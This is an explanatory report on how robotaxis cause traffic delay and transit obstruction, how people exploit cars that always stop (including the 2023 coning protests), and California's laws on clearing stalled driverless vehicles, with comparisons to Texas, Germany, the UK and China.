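Simulations based on Waymo's public motion dataset may also overstate how much today's robotaxis slow traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that the dataset has contained the same driving clips since its release in 2021. The robotaxis in it all left green lights more slowly than those in Phoenix. The human drivers in it were slow too, with an average headway of 2.89 seconds for the second car in a queue, against 2.31 in the camera study. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Waymo's processing smooths out abrupt movements.

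*Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) found that headways varied more in the Waymo and Lyft datasets, which mix human-driven and automated cars, than in three other datasets, and suggests that automated cars may be the reason. Capacity depends only on the average headway, but uneven gaps lead to more cut-ins.

### Could automated cars smooth traffic?

In dense traffic, when one driver brakes slightly and the next brakes a little harder, a wave of slow traffic travels backward. A car that responds more gently can weaken the wave, which would offset some of the capacity lost to longer gaps. Lyu and colleagues cite field experiments from 2018 in which researchers dissipated stop-and-go waves by controlling automated vehicles.

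The automated cars in Lyu and colleagues' own data did not reliably smooth traffic. In simulated lines of 100 vehicles at 22 mph, a small slowdown could grow to about 3.5 times its original size in the worst mixes, where automated cars were common and drove in groups. At 45 mph it grew to up to about 1.4 times its original size, and at 67 mph it hardly grew at all. Driving more cautiously by leaving longer gaps would not necessarily help, because the growth depends on how a car reacts when the one ahead changes speed. Lyu and colleagues argue that designers could improve this reaction without reducing road capacity.

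### Delay behind a blocked lane

A stalled robotaxi causes a larger and more sudden loss. Let *v* be the number of vehicles arriving per hour, *c* the road's normal capacity, *b* its capacity while the robotaxi blocks a lane, and *t* the length of the blockage in hours.

During the blockage, the queue grows by *v* − *b* vehicles per hour and reaches (*v* − *b*)*t*. After the robotaxi leaves, the queue shrinks by *c* − *v* per hour, so it takes another (*v* − *b*)*t* / (*c* − *v*) hours to clear. On a graph of queue length against time, this makes a triangle, and its area is the total delay in vehicle-hours:

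total delay = ½*t*²(*v* − *b*)(*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *v*)

Suppose a robotaxi blocks one of a street's two lanes in one direction for 15 minutes, cutting capacity from 1,800 to 900 vehicles per hour while 1,200 arrive per hour. The queue reaches 75 vehicles and takes another 7.5 minutes to clear after the lane reopens. The total delay is about 14 vehicle-hours, or an average of a little under two minutes for each of the 450 vehicles that arrive during those 22.5 minutes.

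| Change to the example | Total delay (vehicle-hours) |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| The blockage lasts 2 minutes | 0.25 |
| The blockage lasts 30 minutes | 56 |
| 800 vehicles arrive per hour | 0 |
| 1,600 vehicles arrive per hour | 98 |
| The robotaxi blocks both lanes | 113 |
| Cautious cars have cut the capacity to 1,600 (800 while one lane is blocked) | 25 |

Doubling the time a lane is blocked quadruples the delay, because more vehicles join the queue and the queue takes longer to clear. Heavier traffic has an even stronger effect. The last row uses the capacity of a lane where half of the cars keep a headway of 2.5 seconds. This loss of capacity would delay nobody while both lanes were open, but it nearly doubles the delay from a stall.

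The number of stalls is therefore a poor measure of the delay they cause. About 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the December 2025 blackout ended only when people retrieved the car. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, so the durations in this example are invented. If each of those 63 stops had blocked the example street for 40 minutes and every other stop had lasted two minutes, the 63 would have caused 100 vehicle-hours of delay each and 94 percent of the total. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the March 2026 hearing to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo gave more detailed data to the state's utilities regulator, but the city cannot see it because the company claims confidentiality, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

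The best public evidence of how long a blockage typically lasts is the length of phone calls about stalled cars. Calls from the city's traffic management center to Waymo about such cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to Futurism, which cites records obtained by Fast Company. A 20-minute blockage would cause 25 vehicle-hours of delay on the example street. But the blockage and the call may differ in length, because the car may have stopped well before the call began or moved off while the caller was still on hold.

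### When the formula breaks down

If traffic arrives at or above the normal capacity, the queue never clears and the formula does not apply. If arrivals stay below the reduced capacity, as in the row with 800 vehicles, no lasting queue forms.

In a city, the biggest problem is the space that queues take up. At 7.5 meters per vehicle, the 75 vehicles in the example fill both lanes for about 280 meters, which is longer than many downtown blocks. The queue then reaches the junction behind it and stops drivers who weren't going to use the blocked street. Their cars may block the next junction, and the total delay can become many times what the formula gives. Cautious cars cause this sooner because they stop farther apart. In Lyu and colleagues' model, an automated car stops 4.9 meters behind another automated car on average, while a human driver stops 2.4 meters behind another human driver. If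 each car is 5 meters long, the automated queue is about a third longer.

The formula can also overstate the delay. Drivers who see the queue may take other streets, although this adds traffic there. The delay from a very short stall depends on the traffic lights, since a robotaxi that stops for 30 seconds during a red light may delay nobody. When several robotaxis stall in the same jam, adding up their separate delays counts some of the waiting twice.

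Finally, the formula counts vehicles rather than people. If a bus with 40 riders is delayed 41 minutes, its riders lose 27 person-hours in total. The 14 vehicle-hours in the example come to only 21 person-hours if each car carries 1.5 people. A tram is worse off than a bus because it cannot steer around a car on its tracks.

### Delays to buses and trams

SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's Muni buses and trams, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of these, immobilized Waymo cars blocked Muni vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. SFMTA gives no delay for the other six. It considers the count much too low because staff prioritized service over paperwork and controllers described further cases only verbally. The outage itself also disrupted traffic, so the robotaxis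 may not have caused all of the delay.

48 Hills describes a city letter, from when Cruise was still operating, about three cases in which four stalled robotaxis blocked four Muni lines. The letter estimated that the stalls would have delayed 11,700 riders at peak hours, but none of them happened then. It also said that 88 percent of the incidents it covered occurred on streets that Muni uses, which suggests that stalls often put transit at risk.

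Coverage of the July 4, 2026 stalls includes plenty of blame but no usable figure for how much they delayed other traffic. *Headlines, July 7* (Rudick, 2026) lists local reports that Waymo's cars had jammed up Muni buses. Uber, which competes with Waymo for rides in San Francisco, also blamed Waymo's cars in a letter, according to *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026). SFMTA said its system could not cope with 41,000 additional riders, according to *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

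Robotaxis also obstruct buses when they stop on purpose. Electrek (2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco from January 2025 to mid-July 2026. The most common offense, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Other tickets were for double parking and obstructing traffic. A ticket doesn't record whether a bus was waiting, so these figures can't be used to calculate delays.

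Other vehicles block buses too. SFMTA's *Post Incident Summaries* (2026), which logs Muni delays of at least 30 minutes, shows that an illegally parked vehicle forced the 66 Quintara bus to detour for 49 minutes on February 28, 2026. That is longer than the worst Muni delay the agency reported from the blackout. A fair comparison would need the total delay each kind of vehicle causes, adjusted for how much each drives on Muni's streets.

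SFMTA may be able to provide part of this for Market Street, where it has let commercial passenger services operate. It plans to evaluate the change using transit travel times and how much they vary, the intervals between transit vehicles, and service disruptions. The evaluation covers all of these passenger services, so SFMTA will also need to separate the effect of robotaxis from that of human-driven cars.

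## People who take advantage of cars that always stop

People can also make a robotaxi block a lane on purpose, because a car that stops for every possible hazard will stop when someone steps in front of it or puts a traffic cone on its hood. Roboticists had studied a related problem in crowded rooms, where a robot could stop moving even though nobody was trying to block it.

### The freezing robot problem

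In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot trying to cross a crowd finds every way forward unsafe and either stands still or swerves needlessly. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman traces the problem to planning software that predicts each person's path separately, as if nobody would react to the robot.

The uncertainty in such a prediction grows with every second it extends into the future. If, for example, the software can estimate a pedestrian's sideways speed only to within 0.3 meters per second either way, then five seconds later she could be anywhere in a band 3 meters wide, and a few such bands would cover a whole street.

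Trautman found that even perfect prediction does not keep a robot from being overcautious around people. Suppose a robot has a perfect prediction of where everyone will walk, and a row of people is coming toward it shoulder to shoulder. The gaps are too narrow, so it has to go around the whole row, even though the people would have moved aside. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while moving out of the way.

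People get through crowds because everyone gives way a little. Trautman's remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly, so that the prediction includes people making room. He compared several planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy hours. At close to one person per square meter, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. But if the prediction is wrong and someone doesn't move, a cafeteria robot will usually just bump into them, while a car may kill them.

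### Assuming that others behave reasonably

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) builds cooperation into a car's safety rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, though it may still be in one. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) notes that no car can guarantee absolute safety through its own behavior alone.

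RSS defines safe distances from assumptions about what other road users will do. In simplified form, a following car must leave enough room to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes to a stop, calculated as in the earlier rear-end crash example. Suppose two cars are traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 meters per second squared, and the car ahead is assumed to brake at no more than 8 (all invented values). The required gap is then 22 meters. It would be 36 meters if the rule had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly.

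Assumptions about what people will do matter even more around pedestrians. Suppose a car responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared. To be able to stop for anyone who might leap off the curb 2 meters ahead, it could pass pedestrians at only about 8 mph. It can drive at normal speed only by assuming that most of them will stay on the sidewalk.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating assertive driving, which society accepts, from aggressive driving, which it doesn't. *Vision Zero* says overly defensive driving would inevitably block traffic, which is a practical reason to allow some assertiveness. But it is hard to decide what counts as reasonable conduct by other road users. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people who, like Elaine Herzberg, crossed outside a crosswalk.

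### The crossing game

Trautman's planner and RSS both depend on other people cooperating. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, asks what pedestrians will do once they no longer have to give way to cars. Today they usually give way even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An automated car obeys the law and doesn't get drunk or distracted.

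Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) assign hypothetical payoffs to the choice in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*. The first number in each cell is the car's payoff and the second is the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Car drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

The pedestrian's payoff for waiting is −1 whatever the car does. If the car yields with probability *p*, the expected payoff for walking is *p* − 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is better than −1 when *p* is above 99.8 percent. The pedestrian therefore waits if a driver stops 99 times out of 100, but always walks if the car is certain to yield.

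Millard-Ball imagines downtowns in 2050 where people cross at will, children play basketball in residential streets, and automated cars barely move. He sees some good in this, since people might walk and cycle more. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking.

However, the argument only holds if pedestrians are nearly certain that the car will stop. In the table, a 1-in-500 chance that it won't is enough to keep the pedestrian on the curb. If the loss from being hit is set at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, which is probably closer to how people weigh their lives against a few seconds, a 1-in-500,000 chance is enough. Few pedestrians can be that sure the sensors have detected them. Millard-Ball accepts that the car must also have room to brake. The Drive, citing his paper, adds that people have to be able to tell which cars are automated. That is easier with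 a robotaxi covered in sensors, but the car in the next lane may have a human driver.

The game predicts that people will take advantage of these cars mainly where a collision would do little harm, such as in front of a car that is crawling or has already stopped.

### What people do in experiments

Survey results differ on whether people would take more risks around automated cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes an Australian survey of 493 people who reported a greater intention to cross in front of automated cars than human-driven ones in risky situations. In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, a 2025 survey, pedestrians were more cautious around automated vehicles in all but one scenario. Both surveys asked people what they would do, and many respondents had probably never encountered a driverless car.

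Şahin and colleagues instead observed the choices of 36 people delivering pizzas across a busy street in virtual reality. When a gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, they could cross in front of the next car or wait until every car had passed. The researchers had told them that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not. The estimated chance of crossing was 73 percent in front of an automated car and 26 percent in front of a human-driven one.

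The difference seems to come from the risk rather than the automation. Participants could also signal to human drivers, who stopped half the time. In trials where the researchers judged the risk to be equal, the rates were 71 percent for automated cars and 72 percent for human-driven ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because it excludes more than a third of the trials, partly based on what participants did.

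Habit and law also affected whether people crossed. A virtual police officer who caught offenders only half of the time cut the chance of crossing from 38 percent to 16 percent. A mother and child waiting at the curb had no measurable effect. When another pedestrian walked out first, the chance rose to 74 percent, partly because he had already stopped the traffic. One bold person may therefore hold up a car long enough for many others to follow. These results all come from a game in which a crash cost participants at most a couple of euros.

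Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first such test with a real automated vehicle. Their software treats the approach as a series of small games of chicken. Every half second, it randomly chooses full or half speed, using probabilities it calculates from the positions of the vehicle and the pedestrian. The chance that the vehicle has given way rises toward 1 as the two get closer but never reaches it, so the pedestrian can't count on going first.

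Twenty-seven people each crossed the path of a one-seat vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at 0.2 meters per second, and the pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to match its speed. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57 percent of the time. This fairly even split was partly a result of the design, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the two evenly matched. No one faced a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment can't show how much it helped that pedestrians were unsure whether the vehicle would yield.

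Participants behaved as if a collision were about as bad as losing 3 seconds. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports a similar figure for people walking toward each other in a laboratory. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could run them over, participants treated a collision as almost infinitely bad. This fits the prediction that people push in when they have little to fear. Soni and Fox also had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said afterward that they had been deliberately testing the safety operator.

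There is less evidence from real streets. Şahin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid the driver of an apparently driverless car. Some road users obstructed it, out of playful curiosity or aggression, and some stepped in front of it on purpose. Kalantari and colleagues (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals do not behave in line with game theory's Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

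### How assertive could a car be?

If a car can deter people only by threatening to hit them, it has to hit someone occasionally for the threat to be credible. Camara and Fox call this "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" and note that a death that programmers had planned for might count as murder. They discuss milder, more frequent penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water, or driving uncomfortably close.

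They have pursued close driving, which has a serious flaw. The software can't reliably distinguish someone exploiting the car from an elderly person who misjudged the distance, so driving close would frighten both. It would also leave less room to stop if either stumbled.

A car can be firmer without threatening anyone if it keeps moving past people who are still on the curb, pulls away promptly once the road is clear, and stops for anyone in its path. This should discourage people from casually pushing in front of it, but it won't deter someone who is willing to stand in its way or use a traffic cone to stop it.

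### The Week of Cone

In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel began disabling robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods, a tactic known as coning. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* describes Safe Street Rebel as a decentralized and largely anonymous group that wanted car-free spaces, fairer public transit and "the end of car dominance". The group published video instructions and declared a "Week of Cone" before July 13, when the California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on letting Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours.

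A traffic cone placed on a robotaxi blocked some of its sensors, and the car stopped where it was and turned on its hazard lights, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023). A remote assistant could not remove the cone. The car stayed there until a technician came to reset it, KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports. Stopping was reasonable for a car that had lost part of its view, but a human driver could have got out and cleared the obstruction.

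AFP (2023) reported that masked activists had done this dozens of times in a week. A reporter from Mission Local watched them stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street within 45 minutes of setting out. In the activists' experience, company crews could arrive in as little as 10 minutes.

Their immediate demand was that the commission reject the expansion. They also accused the companies of blocking buses and emergency crews, and of working with the police to record people without their consent. Better driving would not have satisfied all of them, since one activist told AFP that "all cars are bad, no matter who or what is driving".

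Waymo called coning "vandalism", according to UnderscoreSF, and said it would notify law enforcement of unsafe interference with its cars. It is unclear how often the police acted on such reports. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protest had little effect on its fleet. The commission postponed its vote on the expansion, but the cones may not have been the reason, because city agencies were also objecting by then. The commission approved the expansion in August.

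### Later obstruction and harassment

Some later incidents were more dangerous. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and set it on fire. That September, a passenger in the city filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number while the car waited. In June 2025, people burned several Waymos during protests in Los Angeles, and the company suspended its service downtown.

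The passenger's case is closest to Millard-Ball's game, because the men could rely on the car to stay still. A human driver might have reversed, edged forward or shouted at them. Such cases are probably rare, but a passenger who was only delayed and frightened may never report the incident, and a reliable rate is hard to find.

California's new immobilization reports will probably include some deliberate stops, since the California State Assembly gives coning as an example of an immobilization that people caused intentionally. The Assembly's list of contents for each report includes how long the car stood and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but not whether somebody stopped it on purpose. A car that drives off once a harasser leaves would not appear in the reports.

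### Did coning demonstrate a public cost?

The activists had a real problem to point to, since San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents of driverless cars getting in their way, according to KQED. Coning drew millions of online views to a dispute that had mostly taken place in regulatory filings. It also showed that any stranger with a cone could take a robotaxi out of service and leave it in a traffic lane.

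A coned car is very weak evidence about ordinary stalls, though, because the activists caused the stall. An organizer conceded as much to KQED, saying that "we don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are" and pointing to the cars' existing failures. The activists could have made their case with videos of those failures, without causing more. In a July 23 online post that KSL TV reproduced, the group did joke that "Comrade Cruise" had trapped drivers by stalling two of its own cars at opposite ends of a block.

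CarExpert's *Activists' simple solution to stopping autonomous vehicles* raises the objection that some coned cars stood in the middle of the street, which was one of the activists' own complaints. The harm depends on the traffic. On the two-lane example street in the previous section, a 10-minute blockage causes about 6 vehicle-hours of delay when 1,200 vehicles arrive per hour. It causes almost none when fewer than 900 arrive per hour, as on most streets late at night. Fifty such blockages in a week would have taken only about eight hours of car time from the companies, so Cruise's claim of little effect is believable.

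The activists could not know whether an ambulance would need the street in the next 10 minutes. A passenger in a car stopped by a cone could get out, but only into a live traffic lane, at night, among masked strangers. The activists could have avoided most of that risk by putting cones only on empty cars parked at the curb, although the videos would have been much less interesting.

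## Laws on clearing stalled vehicles and obeying first responders

Somebody has to move a stalled robotaxi, whether a traffic cone or a failed computer stopped it. California will not require companies to send anyone to do this until July 2028. Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of the state's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that this can leave local emergency crews to deal with the car.

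### Ordering an empty car to move

Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver. An officer can order the driver to back up and can write a ticket if the driver refuses. When nobody is in the driver's seat, California treats the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage" as the operator. For a robotaxi, that is probably the company or one of its employees, and neither can hear orders that an officer shouts at the car.

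California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend or revoke a company's permit but had no milder penalty. Closing a whole service is hard to justify over a few blocked lanes, so the DMV negotiated a voluntary fleet cut with Cruise in August 2023. By June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly.

California has filled these gaps in three steps.

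| Measure | Approved | In force | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1777 | September 27, 2024 | July 1, 2026, for most duties | Quick answers to responders; orders to keep cars out of an area |
| DMV rules | April 28, 2026 | In stages during 2026 | Reports of immobilizations; partial restrictions on permits |
| SB 1246 | September 30, 2026 | July 1, 2028 | Technicians on request; penalties for long obstructions |

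### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) requires a company to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. A person who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each robotaxi must also have a two-way voice device that connects an official beside the car just as quickly.

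The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the law joins these options with "or", remote staff who could only hold a car still would arguably comply, even if the car were blocking an ambulance. The law also sets no deadline for moving the car once somebody has answered.

AB 1777 also lets officials send an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but neither the statute nor the DMV's rules set a deadline for the cars to leave the area. A stalled car cannot follow the instruction. The California DMV changed its draft wording on avoidance areas after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute.

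An agency that wants to send these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary details. A fire department that has not notified the company in advance may not know where to send its message during a fire.

### Notices without fines

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car seemed dangerous.

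California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these notices as a way for police to cite companies. But a notice is closer to a formal complaint than a ticket, because it carries no set fine and, under AB 1777, creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

The California State Assembly also objected that the police need not send the DMV a copy of the notice. Under the rules the DMV adopted, that is true only after a traffic stop, when the officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration papers. The DMV then relies on the company to report its own violation. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the DMV and the company.

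The graded restrictions probably matter more. The DMV can now reduce the number of cars in an area, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a person on board. It can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, and lift it once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. These measures suit stalls because a company could lose access to a crowded waterfront on the Fourth of July and still operate elsewhere. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. That decision concerned construction zones, but it suggests that the DMV is willing to use these restrictions.

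### What counts as an immobilization

California counts a stall as a "vehicle immobilization" only if the car stops in an active travel lane on a public road while operating driverless, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely.

| Invented example | Immobilization? |
|---|---|
| A computer fails in a travel lane, and a technician drives the car away after 25 minutes | Yes |
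| A car blocks a junction for six minutes, then drives on after a remote assistant replies | No |
| A car with a failed sensor reaches the shoulder and waits there for a tow truck | No, because it is outside the travel lanes |
| A police officer drives a hesitating but working car out of an ambulance's way | Unclear, because the car might have moved off by itself |

The last example resembles the blockage in Austin in March 2026. A company could argue that its car was still able to drive and that the officer didn't wait, so the stalls that responders resolve fastest may be the easiest to leave out.

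Companies file a report each month, even if they have nothing to report. For each immobilization, they must give the date, time, vehicle number, speed limit, and location to within about 11 meters. They must also state how many minutes the car stood before somebody drove it, what the ADS or a remote assistant had tried, and how the car left. They must say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, police station or fire station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized within 50 meters of each other.

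Companies are allowed to report that a command from a remote assistant moved the car, but a car that drives away by itself after such a command doesn't seem to meet the definition of immobilized. Unless the DMV clarifies this, companies could count the same kind of stall differently.

### Why the reports are an improvement

The old disengagement reports recorded each time the autonomous mode switched off during testing, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The California DMV dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". They were even less informative about obstruction, since a robotaxi that blocked a bus for 20 minutes with its ADS still running might not have produced a disengagement. Companies also had to file them only for vehicles operating under a testing permit.

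Immobilization reports record where a vehicle was stuck and for how long, the main facts a city needs to estimate delay. The city could combine this information with its own traffic counts for each location and apply the queue formula from the section on traffic delay.

According to the California State Assembly, the duty covers commercial fleets as well as test vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires companies applying for a first driverless commercial permit to report their immobilizations from the previous 12 months. The reporting requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, so the data still cover only a short period.

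The main weakness is that the reports exclude cars that eventually drive on, which were about 96 percent of the long stops in the December 2025 blackout. The reports also don't record when an official first asked for help, so the DMV cannot distinguish a company that took 25 minutes to respond from one that nobody called for the first 20 minutes.

### Technicians and penalties under SB 1246

California Legislature's *SB 1246* (2026), written by Senator Dave Cortese, requires companies to send people to the scene. The bill lists the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) as its source. The Assembly passed it 65 to 11, and the Senate approved the final version 28 to 7.

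According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must immediately dispatch a "local incident technician" when it learns that one of its cars is immobilized, obstructing traffic or creating a hazard, or when an emergency official or a 911 center asks. Emergency officials include traffic and parking officers. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car or have it towed.

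The law sets no deadline for the technician to arrive. By July 2028, the DMV must adopt guidelines on reasonable response times, taking into account factors such as location, traffic and fleet size.

Other duties address what went wrong in the blackout. A company must have enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions it expects to need. Its remote staff must be able to respond immediately to every call or incident, unless a wider network failure outside its control cuts the connection. If a shared fault disables many of its cars, the company must tell local governments and dispatchers where they are. The capacity requirement depends on the company's own planning, which in Waymo's case had not prepared it for the surge before December 2025.

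According to the act's introductory findings, anyone giving remote input to a moving car must be in the United States, but the binding provision covers only remote drivers. Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines, who advise the cars without driving them, can apparently keep working from there.

City attorneys and county counsels can sue over a failure to dispatch a technician or to give notice of a fleetwide failure, with a penalty of up to $5,000. The penalty rises to up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car obstructs or interferes with an emergency or police operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These penalties don't cover a late answer on the emergency line or a missed report, so enforcing those duties falls mainly to the DMV. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is too broad in saying that violations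 other than such obstruction carry fines of up to $5,000.

### One stall, minute by minute

In this invented example, a robotaxi's main computer fails and the car stops in a travel lane. A few minutes later a fire breaks out farther along the street.

| Minute | Event | Company's duty in December 2026 | Company's duty from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car stops and reports a fault | No duty to send anyone | Dispatch a technician at once |
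| 5 | A police officer presses the car's call button | Answer within 30 seconds | The same |
| 7 | Remote staff cannot move the car, and the officer requests a technician | No duty to send one | The technician should already be on the way; the 30 minutes start |
| 10 | A fire dispatcher sends a geofencing message | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area by minute 12 | Also acknowledge the message by minute 12 |
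| 14 | A fire engine meets the stalled car and has to turn back | No further duty | No further duty |
| 31 | A technician drives the car away | Report a 31-minute immobilization that blocked an emergency vehicle | Also record the technician's response time |

In 2026 the company could do all this without breaking any rule on clearing the lane. In 2028 it would probably avoid the $10,000 penalty, because the car left 24 minutes after the officer's request. That penalty becomes possible only after minute 37. But the company could owe up to $5,000 if it had waited for the request before dispatching anyone.

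If the steering and brakes still worked, the officer might drive the car away at minute 7, as the officer in Austin did. If a remote assistant had got the car moving again at minute 13, just before the fire engine arrived, the stall would probably not appear in the monthly reports. It might appear in the records that SB 1246 requires from 2028, which cover "obstructions" as well as immobilizations, though the law doesn't define an obstruction. The DMV must publish quarterly summaries of those records for each company.

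### Rules elsewhere

Texas relies more on planning. A 2025 law, implemented in 2026, requires companies to get state authorization to run driverless commercial vehicles. They must give the Department of Public Safety a plan that explains how responders can reach the company's support staff, recognize whether the ADS is engaged, and remove the vehicle from the road. The state can suspend or restrict an authorization if a vehicle endangers the public. The statute has no equivalent of California's 30-second or 30-minute limits, and Austin cannot add them because Texas bars cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles.

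The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill in Congress, would create federal duties in the area that NHTSA's July 2026 letter addressed. The bill has not become law, so companies have no such federal duty to clear a stalled car.

When a car enters a minimal risk condition, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a human technical supervisor to contact the passengers without delay and start whatever measures are needed to protect traffic. This duty begins when the car stops, before any official has asked for help. From 2028, California's duty to dispatch a technician will begin at the same point. The German act sets no time limit for clearing the lane.

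The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators who are responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a human in charge. The government must also consult emergency services before permitting an automated passenger service likely to affect them substantially. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

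China has gone further than California on staffing. In 2023, its transport ministry issued trial guidelines that call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The guidelines did not prevent the stoppage in Wuhan.

### Do cities subsidize the companies?

Senator Dave Cortese argued that companies should not be able to deploy cars and "leave first responders to figure out the consequences", according to his office. San Francisco's emergency managers made much the same complaint after the blackout.

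Towing seems to have been a modest burden that night, since responders moved only two cars themselves. The greater burden on the city was the staff time and attention its emergency managers spent calling the company repeatedly. A single stall can also occupy an officer for a long time, as one did during the grass fire near Redwood City.

Taxpayers also pay for police help when ordinary cars break down, so public help for robotaxis is not in itself a special subsidy. But an ordinary car usually has a driver who can steer while somebody pushes. A robotaxi company saves that driver's wages and, when the car fails, leaves part of the driver's work to whoever is nearby.

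SB 1246 reduces this transfer by making the company send its own people. It doesn't let a city bill the company for each officer's time, and the penalties go to the city only if it sues and wins. A fee for each callout would recover the cost more directly and give companies a reason to prevent short stalls.

### Fixed ratios and arrival times

An early version of SB 1246 required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician at the scene within 10 minutes. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, called such mandates arbitrary. It argued for standards based on performance, such as how often cars request help, and said the state should first see how AB 1777 and the DMV's rules worked.

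Legislators first loosened the staffing and arrival-time requirements to one worker for every five vehicles and arrival within 20 minutes at least 90 percent of the time, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. The final law contains neither the ratio nor an arrival time.

The foundation was right about the ratio, which would have required about 1,000 assistants on duty across Waymo's fleet in February 2026 instead of about 70. Most of them would have been idle on a normal day. Even in the hypothetical blackout, about one assistant for every 16 cars could have kept up.

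Its case against arrival times is weaker, because an arrival time measures what matters to people stuck behind the car. The right limit is hard to choose, though. At an average of 24 mph, a technician can travel 4 miles in 10 minutes and 8 miles in 20. Since the area covered grows with the square of the distance, a 10-minute limit needs roughly four times as many bases as a 20-minute limit. On the two-lane example street from the section on traffic delay, it would also cut the total delay from about 25 vehicle-hours to about 6. The extra bases may be worth paying for in downtown San Francisco but not on a rural highway, so it makes sense for the DMV to vary the limit by place.

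The DMV's response times will be guidelines, and cities cannot sue a company just for missing one. If the DMV doesn't enforce them through permits, a company could avoid the $5,000 penalty by immediately dispatching a technician who is an hour away.

Another dispute was over who may do the work. By June 2026, the bill required technicians to work for the manufacturer or for a contractor with at least 50 technicians. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, called this "seemingly arbitrary" for public safety, since a small towing company might be closer. It also identified possible benefits for local employment, which fits the union's role in the bill. The final law also lets a contractor of any size use a tow operator that already works with a public agency.

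### Too many alerts for dispatchers

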